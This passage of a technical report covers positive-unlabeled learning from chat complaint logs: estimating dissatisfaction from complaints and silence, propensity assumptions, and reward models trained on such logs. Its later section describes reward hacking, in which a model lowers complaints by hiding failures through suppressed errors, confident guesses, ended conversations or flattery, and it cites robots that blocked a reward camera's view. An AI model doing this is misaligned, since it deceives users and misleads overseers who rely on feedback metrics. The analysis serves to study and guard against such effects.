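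In this case the range for π runs from 6% to 40%, which still includes the true 30%. An operator who reports only the upper end, as these estimators do, needs a reason to believe that some kind of conversation leaves every user dissatisfied.

Outside information can correct the estimate. Zhu and colleagues show that knowing the true dissatisfaction rate for one kind of conversation is enough. If the operator interviews 100 randomly chosen users with cut-off replies and 75 say they were dissatisfied, then c = 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. Allowing for sampling error in the interviews, π would be between about 27% and 33%, as long as the complaint rates are accurate. An upper limit on the dissatisfaction rate also helps. If the operator knows that no kind of conversation leaves more than 90% of users dissatisfied, the estimate of π falls from 40% to 36%.

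Yao and colleagues reduce the error without outside information by moving the examples that look most positive into the positive class. In the ideal form of their method, the operator would reclassify all 200 users with cut-off replies as dissatisfied. Only the 50 satisfied users among them would then be counted wrongly, and the estimate would be 35%. Liu and colleagues instead assume a mathematical form for the ratios between the class distributions, which lets them estimate π with a confidence interval. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the assumed form is wrong.

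### What an error in c does to the satisfaction rate

If the operator uses an estimate ĉ in place of c, the corrected satisfaction rate is

**1 − P(S = 1)/ĉ = 1 − π · c/ĉ**

With a complaint rate of 6% and a true c of 0.2, different estimates give these results:

| Estimated c | Dissatisfied users | Satisfaction rate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6% | 94% | +24 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 80% | +10 |
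| 0.25 | 24% | 76% | +6 |
| 0.20 | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 40% | 60% | −10 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 40% | −30 |

Underestimating c distorts the satisfaction rate more than overestimating c by the same amount. An estimate that is 0.05 too high puts the satisfaction rate off by 6 points, while one that is 0.05 too low puts it off by 10. A method that underestimates c can therefore produce as large an error as treating silence as approval, which amounts to setting c to 1. For example, an estimate of 0.10 is closer to the true c than 1 is, but it produces a larger error in the satisfaction rate.

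An error in ĉ multiplies the estimated dissatisfaction for every kind of conversation by the same factor, c/ĉ. If c is 0.20 and ĉ is 0.15, a kind of conversation that fails 40% of users appears to fail 53%, so an operator who reviews every kind that appears to fail more than half of users would review this one by mistake. In training with the 1/c weights, each complaint would count as 6.7 dissatisfied users instead of 5. Bekker and colleagues show that the resulting error in the loss is proportional to 1 − c/ĉ, which is −0.33 when ĉ is 0.15 and +0.20 when ĉ is 0.25.

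If dissatisfied users complain at the same rate under two versions of an assistant, the relative change in dissatisfaction between the versions doesn't depend on ĉ. When the share of all users who complain falls from 6% to 5%, the share who are dissatisfied falls by a sixth, whatever c is. The absolute drop depends on c, and is 1 percentage point if c = 1 but 5 points if c = 0.2.

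## When some users or topics draw fewer complaints

Suppose a service answers 1,000 coding questions and 1,000 health questions. The coding answers fail 30% of users, and half of those users complain. The health answers fail 50%, and a tenth of those users complain.

| | Coding | Health advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Share of them who complain | 50% | 10% | 25% |
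| Complaint rate | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Dissatisfaction estimated with c = 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The health advice is worse than the coding help, but it draws a third as many complaints. An operator who treats silence as approval would calculate an approval rate of 95% for health advice and 85% for coding. Of the 800 dissatisfied users, 200 complain, so the share who complain is c = 0.25. Even if the operator knew c exactly, dividing both complaint rates by it would leave their order unchanged, with estimated dissatisfaction of 60% for coding and 20% for health advice. The overall estimate of 40% is correct, so a survey of overall satisfaction would seem to confirm the correction.

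More generally, let A be the worse of two topics, so that y_A > y_B. It draws fewer complaints than B whenever e_A · y_A < e_B · y_B, which is the same as

**e_B / e_A > y_A / y_B**

In the example, health advice fails users 1.67 times as often as coding help, but it draws fewer complaints because dissatisfied coding users are 5 times as likely to complain. Complaint rates would rank the two topics correctly if more than 30% of dissatisfied health users complained. When two topics are close in quality, a small difference in how often dissatisfied users complain can reverse their ranking. If coding fails 30% of users and another topic fails 33%, the other topic looks better if fewer than about 45% of its dissatisfied users complain, compared with 50% for coding.

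Medical researchers face the same problem. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) gives the example of intimate partner violence. Clinicians diagnose only about 25% of true cases, and that share varies across racial groups, so two groups with the same number of diagnoses may have very different numbers of victims.

Treating silence as approval can still give correct yes-or-no decisions, but only if most dissatisfied users complain. Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, cite a condition from earlier work on wrong labels. If y(x) is the share of users an answer fails and e(x) is the share of those users who complain, then e(x) must be at least 1/(2y(x)) wherever y(x) is at least one half. If an answer fails 90% of users, at least 56% of those must complain, and if it fails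 60%, at least 83% must. Coudray and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the cases that are hardest to classify are often the least likely to be labeled.

### Weighting each complaint by its own propensity

If the operator knows e(x), the earlier weights still work, with e(x) in place of c. For a log of n conversations, where eᵢ is the propensity in conversation i, Bekker and colleagues estimate the risk as

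**risk = (1/n) · Σ { Sᵢ · [ (1/eᵢ) · ℓ₁(xᵢ) + (1 − 1/eᵢ) · ℓ₀(xᵢ) ] + (1 − Sᵢ) · ℓ₀(xᵢ) }**

This is unbiased by the same proof as for a constant c. User i complains with probability Dᵢeᵢ, so the propensities cancel and the expected contribution of conversation i is Dᵢ · ℓ₁ + (1 − Dᵢ) · ℓ₀. This is the loss we would compute if we knew every verdict.

In the example, each coding complaint counts as 2 dissatisfied cases and −1 satisfied case, and each health complaint counts as 10 and −9. The 150 coding complaints then give the correct total of 300 dissatisfied users, and the 50 health complaints give the correct total of 500. The satisfied totals are also correct, at 850 − 150 = 700 for coding and 950 − 450 = 500 for health advice.

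The operator needs the propensity only for conversations that drew a complaint, because a silent conversation contributes ℓ₀ whatever its propensity. But rare complaints make the estimate noisy. In repeated samples, the estimated number of dissatisfied health users would have a standard deviation of about 69, compared with 23 for coding. Coudray and colleagues prove an upper limit on the classifier's expected excess error that depends on n · e_min, where n is the number of conversations and e_min is the lowest propensity in the data. If e_min falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the operator needs roughly five times as many conversations for the same guarantee. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

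Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting fails on a complaint log because the log contains no verdicts from satisfied users. Here it would produce 800 dissatisfied cases and no satisfied ones, so a classifier could minimize its loss by labeling everyone dissatisfied. The negative weights prevent this.

In practice the operator has only an estimate, êᵢ. Each dissatisfied user then counts, on average, as eᵢ/êᵢ users instead of one, and the true risk differs from the average estimate by

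**bias = (1/n) · Σ Dᵢ · (1 − eᵢ/êᵢ) · (ℓ₁(xᵢ) − ℓ₀(xᵢ))**

With ê = 0.25 everywhere, a dissatisfied coding user counts as 2 and a dissatisfied health user as 0.4, so training would give too much weight to coding complaints and too little to health complaints. As with a constant c, estimates that are too low do more harm than estimates that are too high by the same amount. The bias also grows as the classifier's predictions approach 0 or 1, because the difference between the two losses is larger there.

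### Splitting the log by what drives complaining

When e(x) is unknown, Bekker and colleagues assume that it depends on only some of the recorded features, which they call the *propensity attributes*. This is plausible when the person who decides whether to mark a case can't see the other features or doesn't understand them. For instance, a chat user doesn't see the result of an automated check that the company runs on the answer overnight, so the result can't directly affect whether the user complains.

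If the propensity attributes take only a few values, the operator can split the log into groups in which they are constant. Every dissatisfied user in a group is then equally likely to complain, so SCAR holds within the group and the methods of the previous section apply. In the example, the only propensity attribute is the topic. Suppose each topic includes some empty replies, which satisfy no one, and that 50% of coding users and 10% of health users who receive them complain. The operator can then estimate the dissatisfaction rate as 15%/0.5 = 30% for coding and 5%/0.1 = 50% for health advice. An operator who didn't split the log would use the highest complaint rate, 50%, as c for both topics and estimate that only 10% of health users are dissatisfied.

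Each group needs its own region where everyone is dissatisfied, or another assumption that determines c. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives an example where assuming such a region is reasonable, since any web page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever tags the labeler had seen. Without such a region, the estimated dissatisfaction for that group is too high, as it would be for a whole log.

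Splitting also becomes impractical with many attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups. A continuous attribute, such as the user's age, has no natural groups. Because the operator trains a separate classifier for each group, nothing learned about one group helps with another.

Shanmugam and Pierson also split users into groups, but they don't need a region where everyone is positive. They assume that the same features imply the same chance of being positive in every group, and that only the labeling rate differs. For a chat service, this would mean s(x) = c_g · y(x), where c_g is the labeling rate for group g. The groups could still bring different requests. For example, paying users might ask mostly short questions while free users bring mostly long tasks.

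| | Paying users | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate, short questions | 8% | 2% |
| Complaint rate, long tasks | 24% | 6% |
| Share of conversations that are long tasks | 20% | 80% |
| Overall complaint rate | 11.2% | 5.2% |

Paying users complain four times as often as free users about each kind of request. If each kind fails both groups equally often, this difference comes entirely from paying users being more willing to complain. Multiplying the free users' overall complaint rate by four corrects for this and gives 20.8%, which is 1.86 times the paying users' rate. Free users are therefore 1.86 times as likely to be dissatisfied, even though their complaint rate in the log is less than half that of paying users. The operator still doesn't know either group's actual dissatisfaction rate.

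The assumptions are partly testable. If the factor were four for short questions and two for long tasks, at least one assumption would be false, though a constant factor doesn't prove that they are all true. Shanmugam and Pierson also show that the method understates the difference between groups under one likely violation, in which the group with more positive cases is also more likely to be positive given the same features. The method doesn't help compare coding questions with health questions, because no conversation in one topic has the same features as a conversation in the other.

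### Estimating failure and complaining together

Bekker and Davis's algorithm, SAR-EM, fits a model ŷ(x) of dissatisfaction and a model ê(x) of complaining at the same time, without splitting the log. It repeats the two steps of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models when part of the data is hidden. Here, the hidden data are the silent users' verdicts.

1. *Expectation.* Use the current models to estimate the chance dᵢ that user i is dissatisfied. For a complaint, dᵢ = 1. For a silent conversation,

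**dᵢ = ŷ(xᵢ)(1 − ê(xᵢ)) / (1 − ŷ(xᵢ)ê(xᵢ))**

2. *Maximisation.* Refit both models to these estimates:

**ŷ maximises Σ [ dᵢ · ln ŷ(xᵢ) + (1 − dᵢ) · ln(1 − ŷ(xᵢ)) ]**

**ê maximises Σ dᵢ · [ Sᵢ · ln ê(xᵢ) + (1 − Sᵢ) · ln(1 − ê(xᵢ)) ]**

The expectation step uses the formula for the dissatisfied share of silent users from the start of the report. To refit ŷ, the algorithm enters each silent conversation twice, as Elkan and Noto do, with dᵢ in place of their w. To refit ê, it gives each conversation the weight dᵢ, because satisfied users provide no evidence about how often dissatisfied users complain. ê uses only the propensity attributes, while ŷ uses every feature.

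Running the algorithm on the 1,000 health conversations with no features shows why that restriction matters. Suppose it starts by guessing that 20% of users are dissatisfied and 20% of those complain. The expectation step gives each silent user a 16.7% chance of being dissatisfied, so the expected number of dissatisfied users is 50 + 950 × 0.167 = 208. The new estimates are 20.8% for dissatisfaction and 50/208 = 24% for complaining. Their product is exactly the complaint rate of 5%, and further rounds don't change them. If the algorithm starts from 40% and 20%, it stops at 38% and 13%. Both answers fit the log perfectly, but neither is close to the true values of 50% and 10%.

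Features that affect only dissatisfaction rule out some solutions, but the algorithm can still settle on ê = 1 and ŷ = s, which treats silence as approval. To prevent this, Bekker and Davis multiply ê by a factor below 1 in every expectation step. This raises the estimated dissatisfaction of silent users and favours solutions in which everyone is dissatisfied with some kinds of conversation.

Because one model covers the whole log, a topic with clear failures can help the algorithm estimate the propensity in a topic without them, if both functions change smoothly between topics. Bekker and colleagues warn that the method works best when the classes hardly overlap. When they overlap more, they advise keeping ê and retraining the classifier with the propensity-weighted risk. Kumagai and colleagues object that EM methods of this kind are not guaranteed to find the true classifier.

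### Which function describes failure?

Often nobody can list the features that drive complaining, so the operator has to let both models use every feature. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, point out that this creates two ambiguities. The fit to the data stays the same if the operator multiplies one model's output by a constant and divides the other's by it, or if the operator swaps the two models.

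In Weng and Engelhard's simulated patient records, Bekker and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.90 when it was given the features that drove diagnosis. When its propensity model could use every feature, the AUC was only 0.57, and that model had learned to predict the disease. Weng and Engelhard suggest that this happens because the propensity model has the easier task of learning directly from the recorded marks, so it settles first and the other model fits what remains.

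When nobody can name the relevant features, they recommend using the time of each diagnosis as an additional constraint. This works if doctors follow patients long enough to diagnose everyone who has the disease. It would not work for most chat logs, because a dissatisfied user who has closed the window will not complain however long the operator waits.

Another option is to assume a mathematical form for both functions. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, use the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

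**y(x) = σ(β₀ + β · x) and e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ · x)**

They prove that if two pairs of such functions have the same product for every possible x, the pairs are either identical or swapped. The assumed form removes the first ambiguity because a logistic curve multiplied by a constant is not logistic. This works partly because the form builds in the certainty that earlier methods had to assume. A logistic curve that varies with x approaches 1 at one extreme, so the model implies that some conceivable conversations fail almost everyone, whether or not the log contains any.

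The second ambiguity remains because e · y = y · e. A topic's 5% complaint rate fits (y, e) = (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) equally well. Suppose y and e are both logistic functions of the length of a health answer, and that longer answers are worse but draw fewer complaints.

| Health answers | Complaint rate | True y and e | Swapped y and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 50% and 10% | 10% and 50% |
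| Long | 4% | 80% and 5% | 5% and 80% |

An operator who picks the true pair will shorten the answers, while one who picks the swapped pair will conclude that long answers satisfy 95% of users and make the answers even longer.

Furmańczyk and colleagues decide which function is y and which is e by assuming that the absolute values of y's coefficients have the larger sum, though nothing in the log supports this assumption. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) uses the same kind of condition, and its theoretical estimator swaps the two functions if the sum for e comes out larger.

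For the health answers, the condition selects the wrong pair. With length set to 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones, y = σ(1.39 · length) and e = σ(−2.20 − 0.75 · length). The sums are 1.39 for y and 2.94 for e, so the operator would mistake the propensity for the dissatisfaction rate. Most of the larger sum comes from the constant −2.20, which is far from zero because few dissatisfied users complain. The condition is therefore especially risky for complaint logs, where low propensities are normal.

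### If the worst answers drew the most complaints

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (2019), Kato, Teshima and Honda try to recover only the ranking. They assume *invariance of order*, meaning that the cases most likely to be positive are also the most likely to receive a mark. In a chat log, this holds if dissatisfied users complain more readily about the kinds of answer that fail more people. Since s(x) = e(x) · y(x), a kind of conversation with higher y and higher e also has a higher complaint rate, so ranking conversations by complaint rate gives the right order. Swapping y and e does not change this ranking, because both put the conversations in the same order.

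Even when the ranking is right, the sizes of the differences are wrong. If coding answers fail 30% of users and half of those complain, while translations fail 10% and a tenth of those complain, the complaint rates are 15% and 1%. Coding fails users three times as often, but its complaint rate is fifteen times as high. To turn the ranking into yes-or-no decisions, the operator must also choose a threshold, which the ranking doesn't provide.

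Invariance of order is plausible in some fields. A patient with strong symptoms is more likely to have the disease and more likely to see a doctor. Coudray and colleagues give an engineering example, in which a part under greater stress is more likely to crack and the crack is more likely to be found. Some chat failures are similar, such as an empty reply, which is useless to every user and easy to object to.

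But chat users would break the invariance of order assumption whenever the more frequent failures are harder to put into words, or not worth the effort of a reply. A user who wanted a one-word answer and got a paragraph can object in five words, even if most users didn't mind the paragraph. When a long project goes wrong, the user would have to explain what happened over many messages, and may prefer to start again elsewhere. In the opening example, health advice fails more users than coding does but draws fewer complaints per dissatisfied user, so an operator who relied on the assumption would rank the two topics in the wrong order. The double logistic model allows e to fall as y rises, as Rejchel and colleagues note, but it needs the coefficient condition to tell the two functions apart.

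### Errors that users don't notice

These methods all assume that the log records everything that affects whether a dissatisfied user complains. Rejchel and colleagues give the example of an app in which patients report migraines. Whether a patient reports an attack may depend on the pain and on the patient's age and skill with the app. Chat logs rarely record such traits, including one of the most important, the user's ability to notice an error.

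If D is the user's verdict at the time, a user who believes a false answer counts as satisfied. An operator who cares whether the advice was sound has to define D as the verdict the user would give after learning the facts. Under that definition, users may also stay silent because they didn't notice the error, so the propensity is the chance that a user notices the error multiplied by the chance that a user who has noticed it complains.

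Suppose 1,000 people, 200 of them nurses, ask the same question about a medicine and get the same answer, which leaves out a warning. Most of the nurses already know the warning, so the answer fails only 20% of them, and half of that group complains. The answer fails 50% of the other 800 people, and 5% of that group complains.

| | Users | Failed by the answer | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 200 | 40 | 20 |
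| Others | 800 | 400 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 440 | 40 |

Nurses make half of the complaints but are only 9% of the users whom the answer failed. The operator can't correct for this imbalance if the log doesn't record users' professions. Selection is not at random here, as with the newcomers and regular users.

If the nurses stop using the service and other people take their place, the answer will fail 500 users instead of 440, but complaints will drop from 40 to 25. Nothing else in the log will change. An operator who had correctly measured the average propensity as 40/440, or 9%, before the nurses left would now estimate 275 failures and conclude that the advice had improved.

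Better logging can record some of the steps between a bad answer and a complaint. In *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023) use records of what each user saw to study systems in which a user can mark an item only after seeing it. A chat service could record whether a user scrolled to the end of an answer, but not whether the user spotted the mistake. To estimate how often users miss errors, the operator needs information from outside the log, such as experts' verdicts on a random sample of silent conversations.

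## What a reward model learns from complaints and silence

A reward model fitted to a complaint log is a classifier whose estimates developers use as scores. As the log grows, the score for a prompt and response x approaches a function of y(x) and e(x) that depends on how the operator treats silent conversations. The table applies five treatments to the coding and health answers from the last section. Coding answers fail 30% of users, and half of those users complain, while health answers fail 50% of users, and a tenth of those complain.

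| Treatment of silence | Estimated dissatisfaction | Coding (true: 30%) | Health (true: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as approval | e · y | 15% | 5% |
| Drop it and compare complaints with praise | e · y / (e · y + p · (1 − y)) | 68% | 50% |
| Use complaints alone, as examples to avoid | none | – | – |
| Apply PU weights with an estimated propensity ê | (e/ê) · y | 60% | 20% |
| Estimate failure and complaining jointly | any ŷ for which ŷ · ê = e · y | 15% to 100% | 5% to 100% |

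The second row assumes that a tenth of satisfied users in each topic praise the answer (p = 0.1). The fourth row uses ê = 0.25, the average propensity across the two topics.

### Counting silence as approval

Under this rule a response scores 1 − e · y. The reversed order of coding and health does less harm here than in a quality report, because training compares responses to the same prompt, not coding answers with health answers. If the propensity depends only on the prompt, answers to the same health question are still ranked correctly, but the differences between their scores shrink. An answer that fails 10 percentage points fewer users gains 5 points in coding and only 1 point in health, so training that maximises the average score puts more weight on coding. If the propensity also varies between responses to the same prompt, a worse response can score higher than a better one.

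Meta applied the reverse of this rule to its Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a training set of 1 million examples in which a response is labeled 1 if the user gave it a "Love" reaction and 0 otherwise. The developers over-sampled the positive examples to make up 10% of the data, which changes the estimated probabilities but not the order of responses. If only satisfied users react, the model ranks responses by p · (1 − y), the chance that a user is satisfied and shows it.

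### Comparing complaints with praise

If the log also records praise, the operator can discard the silent conversations and train the reward model to tell complaints from praise. Let p(x) be the chance that a satisfied user praises the response. A user complains with probability e · y and praises with probability p · (1 − y), so among users who spoke,

**odds of dissatisfaction = e · y / [p · (1 − y)] = (e/p) × y/(1 − y)**

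The estimated log-odds are off by ln(e/p). If e/p is the same for every response, this error is constant, so the ranking of responses and the differences in log-odds between them are correct. Counting silence as approval would distort those differences even under SCAR.

The odds of complaint to praise can rank topics correctly even when both propensities differ between topics, provided the ratio e/p is the same. Suppose 2% of satisfied health users praise the answer, compared with 10% of satisfied coding users, and e/p is 5 in both topics. A thousand coding conversations then contain 150 complaints and 70 messages of praise, and a thousand health conversations contain 50 and 10. The odds are 2.1 for coding and 5 for health, so health correctly ranks as worse. If 10% of satisfied users give praise in both topics and the complaint rates stay the same, the health conversations contain 50 complaints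 and 50 messages of praise. The odds for health fall to 1, and health wrongly ranks as better than coding.

In general, a worse response A still ranks below a better response B if

**(e_B/p_B) / (e_A/p_A) < [y_A/(1 − y_A)] / [y_B/(1 − y_B)]**

For health and coding, the right side is 2.33, so the ranking holds as long as e/p for coding is less than 2.33 times e/p for health. For two responses that fail 33% and 30% of users, the right side is 1.15, so a 15% difference in e/p is enough to reverse their ranking.

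This treatment also uses very little of the log. In the example with equal ratios, the operator throws away 1,720 of 2,000 conversations. WildReward comes close to this treatment, since its developers dropped most unclear cases.

### Learning from complaints alone

A log may contain complaints but no praise. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) shows how to train a language model directly on examples of what to avoid, without a separate reward model.

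Let q₀(r) be the probability that the original model gives response r to some prompt, and y(r) the chance that r fails the user. The method aims for a new model that gives each response with probability proportional to q₀(r) · (1 − y(r)), so that responses become rarer the more often they fail. To bring the new model's probabilities q(r) close to this target, training maximises

Σ q₀(r) · (1 − y(r)) · ln q(r) = Σ q₀(r) · ln q(r) − Σ q₀(r) · y(r) · ln q(r)

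Examples of failures are enough to estimate the last sum. The sum before it favours keeping the original model's responses, and apart from a constant it equals −KL(q₀, q), where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original ones. Dividing everything by the overall share of failures gives

**maximise −(average of ln q(r) over failures) − β · KL(q₀, q)**

where β is one divided by that share. In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single β for all prompts and tune it.

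An operator with only a complaint log has to use complaints in place of failures, so choosing β means deciding how to treat silence. Suppose the original model gives one of three responses to a prompt. Overall, 30% of users are dissatisfied. A fifth of dissatisfied users complain, whichever response they received.

| Response | Original probability | Users it fails | Complaint rate | New probability if β = 16.7 | New probability if β = 3.3 |
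|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 2% | 52% | 64% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 16% | 18% | 6% |

If an operator treats the 6% complaint rate as the failure rate, β = 1/0.06 = 16.7. This value counts every response without a complaint as good, and the model hardly changes. The true failure rate of 30% gives β = 1/0.3 = 3.3 and the same result as a full set of verdicts. β therefore plays the same role as c in the earlier corrections, and the operator can't determine it from the log alone either. If e varies, no single β is right, because the method pushes responses down according to e · y.

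The restraint toward the original model is necessary because ln q(r) has no lower limit. In the example, when β is below 2.67 (16% divided by 6%), making response C rarer always improves the objective by more than the restraint's penalty reduces it, however rare C already is. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same failure in training on logged mistakes, where pushing the model away from those mistakes drives the network's outputs toward minus infinity until the model degenerates. It adds that the usual safeguards, including early stopping and a KL restraint, work by reducing the mistakes' influence on training, which limits how much a model can learn from old logs. *FlowCPO* (2026) tested three weights for the push away from bad examples in image generators. A weight of 0.1 made little difference, 1 worsened most measures, and 10 made training collapse.

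Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a similar threshold. On simulated control tasks, learning from rejected actions alone worked only when β was above about 1. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four new responses to each prompt, and the bottom two served as examples to avoid. Gemma improved from these alone if β was high enough, but it learned faster when it was also given the top two.

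Their robot-stacking experiment is closer to a chat log because only 40,000 of its 140,000 stored episodes had good-or-bad labels. Imitating every episode earned an average reward of 24. Adding only the labeled successes raised it to 26, adding only the labeled failures raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The unlabeled episodes helped estimate the restraint. The researchers chose the data to make this effect strong, and the labels marked every failure among the 40,000 episodes, whereas a complaint log misses most failures.

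That difference matters for another success with negative examples, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on only their wrong answers to mathematics problems and often matched or beat standard methods that also use the right ones. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads that probability over the alternatives, in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them. If an alternative is also wrong, the automatic checker flags it when the model next produces it. In a chat log, an alternative that fails users without drawing complaints would never count as a mistake. The mathematics models also learned from fresh answers, so a mistake stopped affecting training once the model stopped making it, whereas a logged complaint stays in the data and continues to affect training.

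### Weighting complaints and estimating two functions

The PU weights of the earlier sections give a correct reward model if the operator knows e(x). With an estimate ê(x), the expected loss at x is

(s/ê) · ℓ₁ + (1 − s/ê) · ℓ₀

A flexible model minimises this by estimating dissatisfaction as s/ê, which equals (e/ê) · y, capped at 1. As before, a constant ê changes the gaps between responses but not their order, except that responses capped at 1 are tied.

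*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* uses such weights to train a model that writes radiology reports. Doctors often leave out findings that are visible on the X-ray. When two radiologists re-read a set of images, they found that the original reports had omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts. For training, an editing program writes two versions of a draft report, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. Ordinary preference training favours the omission whenever the doctor's report doesn't mention the finding, while the weighted version allows for the finding being present in an estimated share of those cases.

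The weights helped models report more of the omitted findings on 500 X-rays that five radiologists had assessed, although the sample was too small for certainty. The weights did not help with enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the enlarged hearts doctors had mentioned differed from those they had left out, so SCAR was false for this finding. Setting the share of positives too low was safer than too high, but lost some of the benefit.

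In other applications, the class prior is not a share that an operator could measure. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* treats one user's past writing as positive examples and other users' writing as the unlabeled mixture. No text belongs to both sets, so the paper reinterprets the class prior as a coefficient for how much the users' preferences overlap. Its loss is still relevant to chat logs because it needs only single responses marked good or bad, while many methods need two responses to the same prompt.

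Jointly estimating the probability that a response fails (ŷ) and the probability that a dissatisfied user complains (ê) removes the need to supply ê, but the log still determines only the product ŷ · ê. If the two functions are swapped, the product stays the same, but the reward model scores responses by how rarely dissatisfied users complain. Wang and colleagues built ImplicitRM for logs of users copying responses. Its loss is unbiased only if its estimates of who was satisfied and who was disposed to act are already correct.

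### Two ways to reduce complaints

So far the responses have been fixed and only the scores could be wrong. Once developers train a language model to maximise those scores, the responses change too. If silence counts as approval, the highest-scoring policy (the rule by which a model chooses its responses) is the one that minimises s = e · y. A policy can lower y by failing fewer users, or lower e by making the users it fails less likely to complain. In the table, y is the share of users who would be dissatisfied if they knew the facts.

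| | Users failed (y) | Share who complain (e) | Complaint rate | Apparent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 20% | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| Real fix | 20% | 20% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Failures harder to notice | 35% | 10% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The model with hidden failures receives the higher reward, although it fails more users than the original did. For small changes, the percentage change in the complaint rate s is the sum of the percentage changes in the failure rate y and the share of failures reported e, so a 5% cut in either reduces complaints by the same amount. After halving e, the model could fail up to 60% of users before complaints returned to their original level.

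This can happen without any developer intending it, because training favors responses that the reward model predicts will draw fewer complaints. Code that suppresses its own error messages gives the user nothing to object to. A guess stated confidently gives the user less reason to check it. If the software looks for complaints in the user's next message, it can't find one after a response that ends the conversation.

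Comparing complaints with praise gives some protection against rewarding hidden failures. If 10% of satisfied users praise each version, the ratio of complaints to praise is 0.86 for the original, 0.50 for the real fix and 0.54 for the hidden failures, so the real fix scores best by a narrow margin. But the comparison adds a third way to score well, which is to get more praise from users who are already satisfied. If the original model doubled that share to 20%, for instance by flattering users, its ratio would fall to 0.43, and it would score better than the real fix while failing as many people as before.

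PU weights with ê = 0.2, the correct value for the original model, estimate dissatisfaction at 30%, 20% and 17.5%. Hiding failures again gives the lowest estimate, because ê was not updated when e changed.

### Propensities measured on an older model

The overall label frequency c can change even when each kind of failure draws complaints at the same rate. Suppose that among 1,000 users, the original model produces 150 obvious failures, which draw complaints 35% of the time, and 150 subtle ones, which draw them 5% of the time. That gives 60 complaints from 300 failures, so c = 0.2. If a new model produces 50 obvious failures and 200 subtle ones among the same number of users, c falls to 0.11.

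| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All failures | Complaints | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 150 | 150 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 |
| New model | 50 | 200 | 250 | 27.5 | 0.11 |

Dividing the new complaints by the old c gives an estimate of about 138 failures, when the actual number is 250. The new model is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the estimate suggests.

If the log records which failures are obvious, the operator can use a separate propensity for each kind of failure and get the right total. This works only for kinds of response that the old log covers. A new model may write responses that the old one almost never wrote, and for those ê(x) is an extrapolation. Its mistakes may also differ in ways that affect complaining but aren't captured by the recorded features, such as how plausible they sound. The same features then go with a different propensity, which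 the operator can't estimate from old logs.

Training also makes errors in ê more harmful. Where ê is too high, the estimated dissatisfaction is too low, so those responses score well and become more common. An estimate that was right on average for the old model's responses can therefore be too high on average for the new model's. Keeping the new model close to the original limits the damage in one round of training, but small shifts can add up over many rounds, as might happen at a company that retrains as often as Cursor. To keep ê current, an operator would need to collect verdicts from a sample of each new version's users, including those who stay silent.

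### PU rewards in robot control

Researchers ran into some of these problems with simulated robots before anyone applied PU losses to language models. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) starts from a method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from a robot's attempts, and rewards the robot for attempts that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The method treats all the robot's attempts as failures. This is reasonable at first, but as the robot improves, more of its attempts succeed, and the classifier can tell these from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details of the image.

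They instead treated the demonstrations as labeled successes and the robot's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, and trained the classifier with the non-negative loss of Kiryo and colleagues. With 50 demonstrations of lifting an object, the robot came close to the expert's performance. On a harder stacking task, it beat the older method by a wide margin but didn't reach the expert's level.

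Xu and Denil also show what happens when a robot trains against a reward model with errors. In the lifting task, one robot kept earning high rewards after dropping the object, because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, a robot blocked the camera's view of the blocks. Both robots made failure harder to detect but no less common. To address this, Xu and Denil trained a second PU classifier, with situations from the reward model's training data as positive examples and the robot's own experience as unlabeled ones. They cancelled the reward wherever the situation looked unfamiliar to this classifier. An operator could similarly trust a propensity only for responses like those in the log used to estimate it.

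The classifier needs a value for the share of attempts that succeed. Xu and Denil point out that this share should rise as the robot improves, but they kept it fixed and chose it by trial. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. With low values the classifier labeled everything a failure, and with high values, everything a success.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to stored episodes in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They set the share of successful episodes to 0.5 throughout, although it was only about a quarter in their four manipulation tasks. The method still beat imitation learning on all four. On an object-sliding task, it scored 214, compared with 58 when all unlabeled episodes counted as failures and 312 with the true rewards.

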